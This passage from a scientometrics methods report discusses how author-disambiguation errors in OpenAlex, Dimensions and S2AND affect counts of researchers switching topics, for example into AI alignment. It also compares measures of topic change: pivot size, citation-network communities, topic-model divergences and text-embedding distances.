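In S2AND, removing the embeddings lowered F1 by only 0.021, so the other features can largely replace them. But that figure is an average over all authors, and most may never make a large change of topic. For authors who do, grouping works by person could be more accurate without the embeddings, even if it were less accurate for everyone else.

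*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that never counts a change of topic against a match. It joins two records under the same name if they share a co-author or an institution, if their texts are very similar, or if one cites the other. The team applied it to 65,241 Chinese physics papers. Of the 22,293 names it matched using Chinese characters, 246 (about 1%) depended on similar texts because the records shared no co-author or institution, which the system checked first. This suggests that matching need not rely much on topic, at least in a field where people often keep the same collaborators.

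Researchers can test how much their count of topic switches depends on using topic to assign papers to people. Because S2AND's code is public, they can retrain it without embeddings, titles, venues and references, rebuild the profiles and count the switches again. If the count rises sharply, some of the extra switches will be real and others will come from new merges that wrongly combine different people. Checking the extra cases by hand would show which are real.

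### Measured error rates

OpenAlex's description of its matching gives no precision, recall or F1. Several outside tests exist, but they measure different things.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, sampled 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe who had been corresponding authors in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. Each regional sample covered three disciplines and three levels of output, with 100 people in each combination. Zhao and Chen used language-model agents with web search to determine which papers belonged to whom, and compared the results with the databases' profiles.

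Of the 900 Chinese researchers, 87 had more than one OpenAlex profile and 72 had none. Of the 900 Americans, 54 had more than one and 108 had none. Recall was above 90% in information and electronics, the discipline closest to AI. Zhao and Chen report that precision was not high in any region, which suggests that some profiles combine works by different people.

These splitting rates of 10% and 6% probably understate the problem for whole careers. The test covered only five years, and few people make a large change of topic in that time. Some participants also had fewer than three papers, and a person with only one paper cannot be split.

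Porter's much larger audit compares OpenAlex and Dimensions with the publication records of 30 institutions, where staff or their colleagues had confirmed most of the authorships. A separate test takes authors whose ORCID record exactly matches one of the databases and counts the works that the other database attributes to them.

| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |
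| Attributed works that the institution had confirmed | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Authors with more works than the agreed number | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| Authors with fewer works than the agreed number | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| Profiles with more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

An unconfirmed work may still belong to the researcher, since the institution may not have recorded it. The splitting rate is more informative. Excluding the many OpenAlex profiles that contain a single paper only reduces the rate from 35.1% to 32.8%.

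Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions and the software that holds the institutions' records. That software can also suggest Dimensions publications to researchers but does not draw on OpenAlex, so the comparison may favour Dimensions. This is less likely to explain OpenAlex's high splitting rate. The audit covers only journal articles, and 28 of the 30 institutions are in mainly English-speaking research systems, so the rates for AI conference papers could be quite different.

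New papers are especially likely to be assigned to the wrong profile. Porter examined works that Dimensions had added between October 2025 and September 2026 to profiles with a reliable history. OpenAlex attributed 79% of them to the same researcher. Most of the rest were in profiles that OpenAlex had created since November 2025, and 93% of those new profiles held three works or fewer. Studies of recent moves into alignment need these papers, but a researcher who switched in 2025 may have a long profile on the old subject and a separate, very short one on the new.

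### Chinese names

Chinese names lose information when written in the Latin alphabet. Several different given names become "Wei", and the 100 most common family names cover about 87% of China's population. When She and colleagues converted the names in the physics papers they studied to Pinyin, the standard romanisation, 81,177 distinct names became 68,601.

Their system still reached an F1 of 0.88 with Pinyin and 0.89 with characters. But the test used only 80 pairs of records, and the two annotators initially agreed on 70 of them. The annotators started from names and paper titles, so they may have taken different subjects as a sign of different people, the same assumption that causes problems in the databases.

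S2AND did worse on Aminer, a dataset of mainly Chinese names. Trained on the other datasets, it scored 0.710 on Aminer and 0.963 on a set of mathematics papers. In Zhao and Chen's data, China had more corresponding authors in information and electronics than any other country. A test on mostly Western names may therefore overstate how well a database identifies AI researchers.

### OpenAlex's unfinished rebuild

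OpenAlex planned to release a complete rewrite of its author matching by the end of March 2026. The team needed verified lists of authors and their papers to test the new system, and Demes (2026) asked users for them that month in *Author profile work coming soon*.

In April, OpenAlex reported that it had separated about 3.2 million merged profiles in which conflicting ORCID identifiers revealed more than one person. Its next task was to join profiles that belonged to the same person. A snapshot from between these two stages should contain fewer false topic switches than before, but it would still miss the real switches hidden when one person's work was split across profiles. Porter's figures come from the release of 14 October 2026, so such splitting was still common six months later.

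The team had also computed embeddings for 106.7 million authors. If the new system uses these embeddings to decide which works belong to the same person, it may depend on topic more than the old one did.

A study should take all its author profiles from one snapshot. OpenAlex replaced every author identifier in July 2023, so if a study matched authors across that change by identifier alone, every career would appear to end at the same time. Dimensions is also due to update its author matching, as Digital Science's *Who wrote what?* announces.

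### Language models

Recent systems use language models to infer who wrote a paper from its text. Tuccari and colleagues matched Italian academics' career records to Scopus profiles by combining text features from language models with networks of co-authors and citations. Their system reached an F1 of 96.7% on 606 hard cases, including people with the same name at the same university. The result is strong, but the task was narrower than sorting all of a person's papers, because Scopus had already grouped the papers into profiles.

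*Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes CrossND, a system that looks for wrong attributions by comparing two databases, AMiner and Microsoft Academic Graph. About 10% of attributions differ between them. Before the comparison, a language model identifies the main topics in an author's profile and removes papers that do not fit. CrossND beat 17 other methods, and AMiner now uses it to help people check attributions.

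The cleaning step could harm a study of switches. In one of the paper's examples, the databases disagree about one of three papers under the name Quanquan Gu. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the papers have different authors because they belong to very different fields. That may well be correct, especially as the databases also give different universities. But the same reasoning, applied to Wei Zhang in 2023, could remove the only paper on reward hacking from a profile with four on robot learning. The risk is greatest just after a switch, when the researcher has few papers on the new topic.

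Comparing databases helps somewhat, since a second database may have kept the paper in the right profile. It helps less if both databases rely on topic and make the same mistake. Web search seems more promising, because a CV can show that one person worked on both subjects. Zhao and Chen's agents searched for such evidence, but doing this for millions of authors would be expensive.

### What hand checks can establish

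Many studies check a small sample of profiles by hand, as Lu and colleagues did with 100 authors. If their accuracy of 96% means 96 correct profiles, the uncertainty follows from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the proportion found correct, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 100, the interval runs from 90% to 98%.

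Even the middle of that range can leave many false switches. Suppose 4 of 100 profiles merge people from different fields, and 10 of the other 96 researchers really switched. Then 14 profiles show a switch, and 4 of those switches (29%) are false. If 30 of the 96 had switched, 4 of 34 (12%) would be false. Whether a given profile accuracy is good enough therefore depends on how many of the researchers studied really switched.

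In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues checked whether papers that suggested a change of topic were attributed to the right person. They measured how far a paper's references depart from those in the author's previous three years of work, on a scale from 0 to 1. They randomly selected 10 authors in the Dimensions data who had a paper scoring above 0.95 in 2020. They compared those papers, and 148 earlier ones attributed to the same authors, with CVs, personal websites and profiles on other services. All 10 high-scoring papers belonged to the right person, as did the large majority of all 158 papers.

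This is the right group to check for merges, but it is very small. When every case is correct, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 10 cases that is 10/13.84, or 72%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of very large moves being wrong. The other 148 papers add little certainty because they come from the same 10 people. A few of them also went unverified, and an earlier paper by someone else, wrongly included in a person's record, can make a genuine later paper look like a bigger change than it was.

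The check could not have found cases where one person's papers were split between profiles. If Dimensions had divided Wei Zhang's papers between two profiles, neither would have shown a large move, and Zhang could not have entered the sample. Dimensions says it prefers this kind of error. The check therefore supports the claim that most of the large moves in the data are real, but it does not show how many large moves are missing.

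The test by She and colleagues included 40 pairs that their system had joined and 40 that it had kept apart, so it could detect both different people merged into one and one person split into several. The second group is essential for finding the splits.

For studies of topic change, a better check would start from people. One could choose researchers from staff lists or conference programmes, compile their works from CVs, and look up every work in the database. Another person's papers in the same profile would reveal a merge, and works spread over several profiles would reveal a split. The sample should include many people whose CVs show a change of topic. Suppose the database had split the works of 50 out of 100 people who changed topic and 25 out of 100 who did not. The difference of 25 percentage points, give or take about 13, would be clear evidence that changing topic affects how the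 database assigns works to people.

People with public CVs are probably better established than average, so it would be worth drawing two more samples from the database itself. One would contain profiles that show a switch. The other would contain pairs of profiles with the same name, such as Wei Zhang's two, where one ends and the other begins within a couple of years on a different topic.

A database might contain 2,000 apparent switchers and 10,000 suspicious pairs. If a hand check of 200 of each finds that 20 of the switchers are merges and 6 of the pairs are one person, then the full database has about 200 false switches and 300 missing ones. The corrected total is 2,100, close to the original 2,000, even though one in seven of the real switchers was missing from the list. The number of missing switches is also less certain: its 95% interval runs from about 140 to 640, compared with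 130 to 300 for the false switches. Any further checking should therefore go to the pairs.

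## Measuring topic change from references, categories and topic models

Once a database has grouped a person's works, the simplest ways to measure a change of topic use what the records already contain, such as references, subject codes and the words of abstracts. A reader who doubts a score can trace it to the journals, codes or words that produced it, which is much harder with an embedding.

### Pivot size

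Hill and colleagues, whose hand check of ten very large moves came up earlier, measure change by the journals that a paper cites. They count how often a new paper cites each journal, count how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and compare the two lists of counts by cosine similarity. They call the result pivot size and write it Φ:

Φ = 1 − (n · p) / (‖n‖ ‖p‖)

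Here n is the list of counts for the new paper and p is the list for the past papers. Φ is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the past papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. If a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average Φ across them.

Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had modelled urban crime and scored 0.95 with a paper on forecasting the epidemic. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza and scored 0.51 with a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine candidate. The third had worked on bat viruses and on MERS, a related coronavirus, and scored 0.18. A reader would probably rank the three moves in the same order from the papers' titles alone.

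The pandemic also allowed a test on many more papers, because hardly anyone could have worked on COVID-19 before 2020. The median Φ was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for other papers that year, which means an ordinary paper already scores fairly high. Hill and colleagues also compared Φ with a simpler sign of change, whether a paper's field, out of 22 broad ones, was new to its author. Φ averaged about 0.7 for papers in a new field and about 0.5 for the rest, so a single score of 0.6 is weak evidence for or against a change of topic.

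One move can also raise Φ for several years. Suppose an author publishes at a steady rate and moves completely to a subject with different journals. Φ is 1 in the first year. It is 0.55 in the second, because a third of the past list now comes from the new subject, then 0.11 in the third and 0 in the fourth. The peak gives the right date, but a rule that treated every year above 0.5 as a new switch would count this move twice.

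### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how well papers do when their authors change topic. They used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and called a paper high-impact if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest topic changes, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They named this difference the pivot penalty.

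Some of the penalty comes from differences between researchers who change topic and those who don't. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, Hill and colleagues found a slope of −0.075 between Φ and the chance of high impact. The slope shrank to −0.041 when they compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers.

They also looked at retractions, which give researchers a reason to leave a line of work regardless of their ability. They compared authors who had repeatedly cited a later-retracted paper with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, Φ rose by 0.037 more in the first group, and the share of high-impact papers fell by 0.7 percentage points more. The change in Φ is small but in the direction expected if the measure works.

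Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest moves became published articles, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest moves did so within five years. A database without preprints will therefore miss large moves more often than small ones.

### Who drops out

The study excludes papers with fewer than five references and authors with fewer than five works. Hill and colleagues checked a sample of the excluded papers and found that many were commentaries or editorials, but some lacked references only because the publisher had not shared them. Alignment papers that mostly cite forum posts could also fall below the five-reference minimum.

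The minimum of five works makes splitting errors worse. If a database divides Wei Zhang's seven papers between profiles of four and three, neither profile qualifies, and the study omits Zhang from both its count of movers and its population. The minimum also excludes people early in their careers, even when their records are perfect. For example, a doctoral student with three robotics papers and one on alignment has only four works.

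Φ has no value for an author who published nothing in the previous three years, because that author has no past list. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using all of an author's earlier works and found a similar distribution of Φ, so a longer window is a reasonable choice for people who publish rarely.

### Why journals mislead in machine learning

Journals are a good guide to subject in much of medicine and physics, where many of them specialise. In machine learning, papers on almost any subject may cite arXiv preprints and the same few conferences. Suppose an author's recent papers contain 20 references to arXiv, 10 to NeurIPS and 10 to robotics journals. The author then writes a first paper on reward hacking, with 25 references to arXiv and 10 to NeurIPS. In the order arXiv, NeurIPS, robotics, the lists are (20, 10, 10) and (25, 10, 0), and

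Φ = 1 − (20 × 25 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 0) / (√600 × √725) = 1 − 600/659.5 = 0.09

Φ would still be 0.09 even if the new paper cited no work that the author had cited before, half the score of the virologist who already worked on coronaviruses. Hill and colleagues merge a preprint with its published version when the records are linked, which would reassign some of the arXiv references to conferences. This would not help much if those conferences also cover every topic.

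Conferences can also cause the opposite error. Hill and colleagues point out that publication databases often treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Suppose a roboticist never changes subject, and their recent papers have 10 references to arXiv, 15 to a robotics conference's 2019 proceedings and 15 to its 2020 proceedings. If their new paper has 5 references to arXiv, 5 to the 2020 proceedings and 20 to the 2022 proceedings, Φ is 0.75. If the database combined all years of the conference, Φ would be 0.01.

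Ten small fields showed no pivot penalty, and the three largest were in computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. Hill and colleagues suggest that proceedings which "come and go" create apparent topic changes in computing, which may explain why no penalty appeared there.

Combining the yearly volumes is an easy fix, but venues that cover every subject are harder to deal with. Leaving out arXiv and NeurIPS, for example, would remove all 35 of the references in the reward-hacking paper above.

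A reviewer has also criticized the use of journals instead of fields, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of the paper. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with fields and still found a penalty. They prefer journals because journals capture a wider range of moves and because the quality of field labels is disputed. For alignment, fields would probably be worse than journals because they are so broad.

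### Papers linked by shared references

A more precise approach is to compare the cited papers themselves. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, drew a separate network for each physicist. Each point is one of the physicist's papers, and a line joins two papers if they share at least one reference. Papers on the same subject tend to share references, so they form clusters, which Zeng and colleagues call communities and treat as topics. This method doesn't require a predefined list of topics.

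An algorithm finds the communities by searching for the grouping with the highest modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if papers i and j share a reference and 0 otherwise. kᵢ is the number of papers linked to i, and m is the number of links in the network. δ is 1 if the two papers are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links expected between i and j by chance, so Q is high when communities contain many more links than expected by chance. The setting γ is normally 1, and a higher value produces more and smaller communities.

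Suppose each pair of Zhang's four robot-learning papers shares references, which makes six links. Each pair of the three later papers also shares references, which adds three links. One more link joins the last robot-learning paper to the first paper on reward hacking, because both cite the same textbook. Putting all seven papers in one community gives Q = 0. Separating the first four from the last three gives Q = 0.355, so the algorithm finds two topics and one move between them.

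The textbook did not hide the switch here, but a reference cited in every paper would. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, has over 21,000 citations in OpenAlex. If all seven of Zhang's papers cited it, they would all be linked to one another. Separating the two subjects would then give Q = −0.08, lower than the 0 for a single community, so the method would group all seven papers together and miss the switch.

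One remedy is to give more weight to pairs of papers that share more references. Zeng and colleagues tried this in physics and found that it barely changed the communities. They also repeated the main analysis on computer scientists and got similar results. However, those data end in 2014, before transformers. A study of recent AI research should test the weighted version again, and should probably ignore references that a large share of the field cites.

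The method needs many papers per person. Zeng and colleagues had records for 236,884 physicists and analysed the 3,420 with at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. Lowering the minimum to 20 raised the number to 15,373 and gave similar results, but that is still only 6% of the total. They also ignored communities of one or two papers, so a new topic doesn't count until its third paper, and Zhang's two interpretability papers could not be a topic of their own.

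The physicists who qualified most commonly had about four topics. Half of them had over 70% of their papers in their three largest communities. Zeng and colleagues then calculated a switching probability, the chance that two consecutive papers belong to different communities. It was higher for physicists who started their careers more recently, although the number of topics per person had hardly changed.

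Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that physicists used to finish with one topic before starting another and now work on several at once. This does not necessarily mean that more of them leave a subject for good. A researcher with two continuing projects can have a high switching probability merely because their papers alternate between the two.

### Subject codes and topic models

Physics had a simpler source of topics for many years, because papers in the American Physical Society's journals carried codes from a standard classification, usually one to three per paper. Jia and colleagues used these codes for the comparison of early and late papers described in the first section. They gave each paper a total weight of 1, divided it equally among the paper's codes, and then averaged over papers. If one paper has the codes 68, 89 and 89 and another has 02, 05 and 68, topics 68 and 89 each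 have a weight of 1/3, and topics 02 and 05 each have 1/6.

Missing references don't affect measurements based on subject codes. Jia and colleagues also used the codes to test what kind of moves physicists make. When they replaced each physicist's subjects with randomly chosen ones, most physicists seemed to move a long way, so the real moves are small partly because people tend to choose neighbouring subjects. A study with broad categories will therefore miss many real changes.

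Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, used the same codes and also tried to remove profiles that mixed several people. They calculated the entropy of each author's topics, which measures how evenly the papers are spread across topics, and excluded authors above 2.5. If the logarithm is natural, 2.5 corresponds to an equal spread over about 12 topics, and someone who moved once between two topics has an entropy of at most 0.69. The filter would therefore rarely remove an ordinary switch, but it would also miss a profile that mixes two specialists.

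AI research has no equally detailed codes that cover alignment, so researchers often infer topics from words. The usual method is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a paper as a mixture of topics, then finds the topics that best explain which words occur together. The analyst chooses the number of topics and usually names them afterwards. For example, a topic with high probabilities for "reward", "policy" and "agent" would be named "reinforcement learning".

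*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of careers during the rise of deep learning, used an LDA model with 30 topics and labeled each author with their highest-weighted topic in each active year. This method discards the weights, so the labels can misrepresent how much an author's work changed. An author who goes from 51% robotics and 49% alignment to the reverse gets a new label, while one who goes from 95% robotics to 51% keeps the old label despite a much larger change.

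Word-based topics are particularly hard to use for AI alignment because "alignment" also refers to matching DNA sequences in genetics and matching words in translation research. Other words in the abstract usually make the meaning clear. But a model with only 30 topics for a large field may not create one for AI alignment.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

It is better to keep all the topic shares and compare them. A common measure for this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the lists of topic shares in two periods, and m is their average, then

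JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

The sums run over the topics k, and a topic with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the two periods have the same topic shares and 1 if they have no topic in common.

Suppose all of a researcher's papers in the first period are on robotics, while in the second period a quarter are on robotics and three-quarters are on alignment. Then p = (1, 0), q = (0.25, 0.75) and m = (0.625, 0.375). The first sum is log₂(1/0.625) = 0.68. The second is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.625) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.375) = 0.42. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.55. In the previous example, the divergence is 0.0003 for the author whose label changed and 0.20 for the author whose label didn't.

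Jensen–Shannon divergences from different studies may not be comparable. The maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.69 with natural logarithms, and some software returns the square root of the divergence.

Li and colleagues used the measure to compare AI subfields from 2000 to 2024. They took the 3,000 authors with the most papers in each of five subfields and divided their full publication records into periods. They defined a paper's topic as the OpenAlex subfield of its primary topic. For each author, they averaged the divergence between adjacent periods, and then they averaged over authors to get one figure for each AI subfield.

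Choosing the most productive authors reduces the effect of chance, which is larger when topic shares are based on only a few papers. For example, a researcher who always divides their effort equally between two topics and publishes two papers per period may publish both on one topic in one period and both on the other in the next. The average divergence for such a researcher is 0.28, even though their interests haven't changed. With 20 papers per period, it is about 0.02. However, the sample leaves out newcomers and people who publish little.

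Averaging over periods also makes the result depend on where the periods begin. With five periods, an author who moves completely from one topic to another at a boundary has one divergence of 1 and three of 0, for an average of 0.25. If the same move falls in the middle of a period, that period is split evenly between the two topics, which gives two divergences of 0.31 and an average of 0.16. This matters more for ranking individual authors than for comparing whole subfields, where such differences should largely cancel out.

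### What counts as a large move

Yu and colleagues found no correlation across physicists between J, their distance between early and late papers, and the switching probability. They explain why with two imaginary researchers with 16 papers each. One writes eight papers on topic A and then eight on topic B, which is a complete change of direction but only one switch. The other alternates between A and B throughout, switching with every paper but finishing with the same mixture of topics as at the start.

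The table adds two more careers and two more measures. Each author publishes four papers a year for four years, and papers on A and B cite entirely different journals. J is calculated between the first eight papers and the last eight, the divergence is averaged over pairs of adjacent years, and Φ is the score of the final paper.

| Order of papers | J | Switching probability | Average divergence | Φ |
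|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A, then eight B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| A and B alternately | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Four A, four B, four A, four B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Fifteen A, then one B | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Each career has the highest score on a different measure. The last career is important for a growing field such as alignment, where many people may have written only one paper so far. Φ detects that paper at once, but it would give the same score to someone who wrote one paper on B and never returned to it. J is much better evidence of a lasting move, but only after several papers on the new topic.

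These differences help explain why studies seem to disagree about whether changing topic is good for a career. Zeng and colleagues found that the physicists with the most citations per paper had switched less often than others. Yu and colleagues found that physicists with a larger J were more likely to have their later papers cited more than their early ones. Both can be true, since the first study compares different people and the second compares each person with their own past. Yu and colleagues' sample also leaves out people who tried a new field but published too few papers there to be included, which probably makes moving look more successful than it is.

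### How finely to divide topics

The size of the categories can matter as much as the choice of formula. When Hill and colleagues replaced the 40,225 journals with 154 fields, only 5% of papers had a Φ above 0.5. They saw the same pattern in patents. For the same inventors and patents, pivot sizes fell as the classification went from 210,347 subgroups to nine sections.

The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' use of OpenAlex subfields, since the difference between movers and stayers also didn't show up under those labels in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*. Zhang's move from robot learning to reward hacking has a divergence of 0 if both are labelled artificial intelligence, and 1 if robotics and alignment are separate topics.

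When categories are very fine, two papers from the same continuing project can fall into different ones, which increases the number of false switches. Each category also contains fewer papers, so the shares vary more.

Merging categories can never raise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it can raise the cosine distance. Suppose a researcher writes three robotics papers in one year. The next year they write three more, plus one each on interpretability, reward hacking and oversight of AI systems. With the alignment topics separate, the paper counts by topic are (3, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1, 1), and the cosine distance is 0.13. With alignment as one topic, the counts are (3, 0) and (3, 3), and the distance is 0.29. The divergence is 0.31 in both cases. Cosine distance gives little weight to new work spread thinly over several topics, which may well be how someone explores a new field.

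Category size affects general trends less than individual histories. When Zeng and colleagues changed γ, the number of communities per physicist changed, but the pattern of switching over careers stayed almost the same. This doesn't guarantee that the method dates any one person's move correctly, so a study of individuals should report how many of them gain a switch, lose one or have one change date under finer and coarser categories.

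All the measures so far also treat different topics as equally far apart. A complete move from robot learning to reinforcement learning scores 1, and so does a complete move from robot learning to medieval history. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) takes account of how far apart topics are when it measures the breadth of an author's work. It uses papers from the previous five years and gives a five-year-old paper half the weight of a new one. If qᵢ is the resulting share of topic i, and d(i, j) is the distance between topics i and j, then breadth is

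B = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ qⱼ d(i, j)

An author who divides their work equally between two topics has a breadth of 0.1 if the distance between the topics is 0.2, and 0.45 if the distance is 0.9.

Breadth describes one period, but a similar formula can measure change between two. It is the average distance between a topic from the old period and one from the new, weighted by their shares, minus the average of the two periods' breadths. The result is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a researcher moves entirely from one topic to another, it equals the distance between them. To apply this to alignment, a study would first have to define the topic, since OpenAlex doesn't have one for it, and then calculate its distance from every other topic using citations or the texts.

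## Measuring topic distance with text embeddings

Text embeddings can measure how far apart two works are without a predefined list of topics. They don't need reference lists either, so they work for forum posts as well as papers. But two embedding models can give different distances for the same pair of texts.

### From title and abstract to embedding

An embedding model is a neural network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the surrounding tokens, so the word "policy" ends up with different numbers in a paper on robots than in a paper on taxation.

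The network's lists, one for each token, still have to be reduced to one for the whole paper. *SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) puts a marker before the title and abstract and represents the paper by the marker's final list of 768 numbers. Some other models average the lists of all the tokens.

SPECTER builds on SciBERT, a network that learned to predict missing words in scientific text. That skill alone does not produce good embeddings of whole papers, so Cohan and colleagues trained the network further on citations. Each training example consists of a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that it cites, and a paper P⁻ that it doesn't cite. The training tries to reduce the loss

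L = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

where d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. If the cited paper is at a distance of 2 and the uncited one at 5, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. If the uncited paper is at 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and the training adjusts the network to bring the cited paper closer and push the uncited one away.

For each query paper, Cohan and colleagues chose three uncited papers at random and two that were harder to tell apart from the cited ones. The query paper did not cite the harder ones, but one of its references did. For example, a robot-learning paper might cite a paper on reinforcement learning that cites a study of animal conditioning, and the network has to learn that the study is less closely related. The full training set had about 684,000 triplets.

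Only training requires citations. The trained model uses just the title and abstract, so it can embed a new paper immediately. It can also embed a forum post with no references, although posts differ from papers in style, which may affect the result.

### SPECTER2 and its adapters

*SciRepEval* (Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPECTER2, a successor to the SPECTER model, and a benchmark of 24 tasks for scientific embeddings. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) reports that SPECTER2 was trained on six million triplets from 23 fields, about ten times as many triplets as SPECTER.

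SPECTER2 also has adapters, which are small extra modules, one each for classification, regression (predicting a number), search, and proximity (ranking papers by how close they are to a given paper). Each adapter gives the same paper a different embedding.

The proximity adapter may make a researcher's change of topic look smaller than it was, although it seems the obvious choice for measuring topic distance. One of its three training datasets trains it to recognise papers by the same author, which may draw one person's works together even when their subjects differ. The regression adapter could separate two works on the same topic just because one is older, since one of its training tasks is to predict a paper's year of publication.

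Using SPECTER2 without an adapter avoids both problems and lowers performance only slightly. *SemCSE* (2025) tested the model on proximity tasks, where it scored 81.10 without an adapter and 81.41 with the proximity adapter.

### Which models perform best

In the same tests, NV-Embed-V2, a general-purpose model with 7.9 billion parameters, had the highest average on SciRepEval as a whole, at 66.19. SPECTER2, which has about 110 million parameters, averaged 65.46. SciBERT, the network from which SPECTER started, scored 57.42. Training a network to compare documents therefore made a much bigger difference than the choice among models already trained to do so.

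The best model differs across other recent tests. *FLeW* (2025) describes a model that scored best on 13 of 19 SciRepEval tasks. *Chain of Retrieval* (2025) names SciNCL, another model that learns from citations, as the strongest on the older benchmark SciDocs. In *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026), SPECTER2 with adapters did better on most tasks than a new model that learns without citations. The paper notes that many of the benchmarks are based on citations, which favours models like SPECTER2.

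*Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) reports a harder test of embedding models. Yoo linked 3.58 million papers through citations and shared references, and divided them into sub-fields and then into much smaller groups, which Yoo calls research agendas. Yoo then counted how many of a paper's ten nearest neighbours, according to each model, came from the same group. In computer science, two random papers share a sub-field 1.2% of the time and an agenda 0.03% of the time.

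| Test | Best model | Best score | SPECTER2 without adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciRepEval, all tasks (*SemCSE*) | NV-Embed-V2 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| SciRepEval, proximity tasks (*SemCSE*) | SPECTER2 with proximity adapter | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Neighbours in the same sub-field, computer science (Yoo) | Gemini | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Neighbours on the same agenda, computer science (Yoo) | Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 23.4% |

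All the models did far better than chance, but most of the neighbours they found belonged to a different agenda. SPECTER2 had the lowest average of the four models Yoo tested across eight fields, even though it had learned from citations and the groups also came from citations. In particle physics and astrophysics, *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) reports only small differences between SPECTER2 and two general-purpose models, Qwen3 and Nomic.

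SPECTER2 is still a reasonable default for broad changes of topic, and a large general-purpose model is probably better for narrow ones. None of these tests checks whether a model correctly measures how far an individual researcher has moved, and none is specific to alignment, so a study of alignment should use at least two models and check whether they identify the same researchers.

Different embedding models may well give different topic distances. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten models on 500,000 publications from 26 disciplines. The models largely agreed on how the disciplines were arranged, with an average agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. They agreed much less about individual papers. Among a paper's 25 nearest neighbours within the same discipline and five-year period, two models had only about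 eight in common.

### Three ways to compute the distance

A researcher usually has several earlier works, and there are at least three ways to combine them. For example, a researcher's earlier works might be at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and their new work at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two works is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

The average-pair distance is how different the new work is from a typical earlier one. The new work has a similarity of 0 to the first earlier work and 0.6 to the second, so the distances are 1 and 0.4, and their average is 0.70.

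The **average position** of the earlier works is (0.9, 0.3), which has length 0.949. Its similarity to the new work is 0.3/0.949 = 0.316, so the new work's distance from the centre of the researcher's earlier work is about 0.68.

The researcher's closest earlier work is at a distance of 0.40. The distance to the closest earlier work is the best guide to whether the researcher has done anything similar before.

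The three results can differ much more when the earlier works are on unrelated topics:

| Earlier works | New work | Average pair | Average position | Nearest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the researcher continues one of two existing topics, yet the average pairwise distance is 0.50. In the third row, the new work combines the two topics for the first time, yet its distance to the average position is 0, even though the researcher had never worked at that position before.

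A short formula connects the first two measures. If ū is the average of the earlier works and x is the new work,

average pair distance = 1 − ‖ū‖ × cos(ū, x)

The length ‖ū‖ is 1 if all the earlier works are at the same position, and it shrinks as they spread out. The average pair distance therefore increases with the breadth of a person's past work as well as with the size of the move, so it tends to make people with wide interests look as if they are always changing topic.

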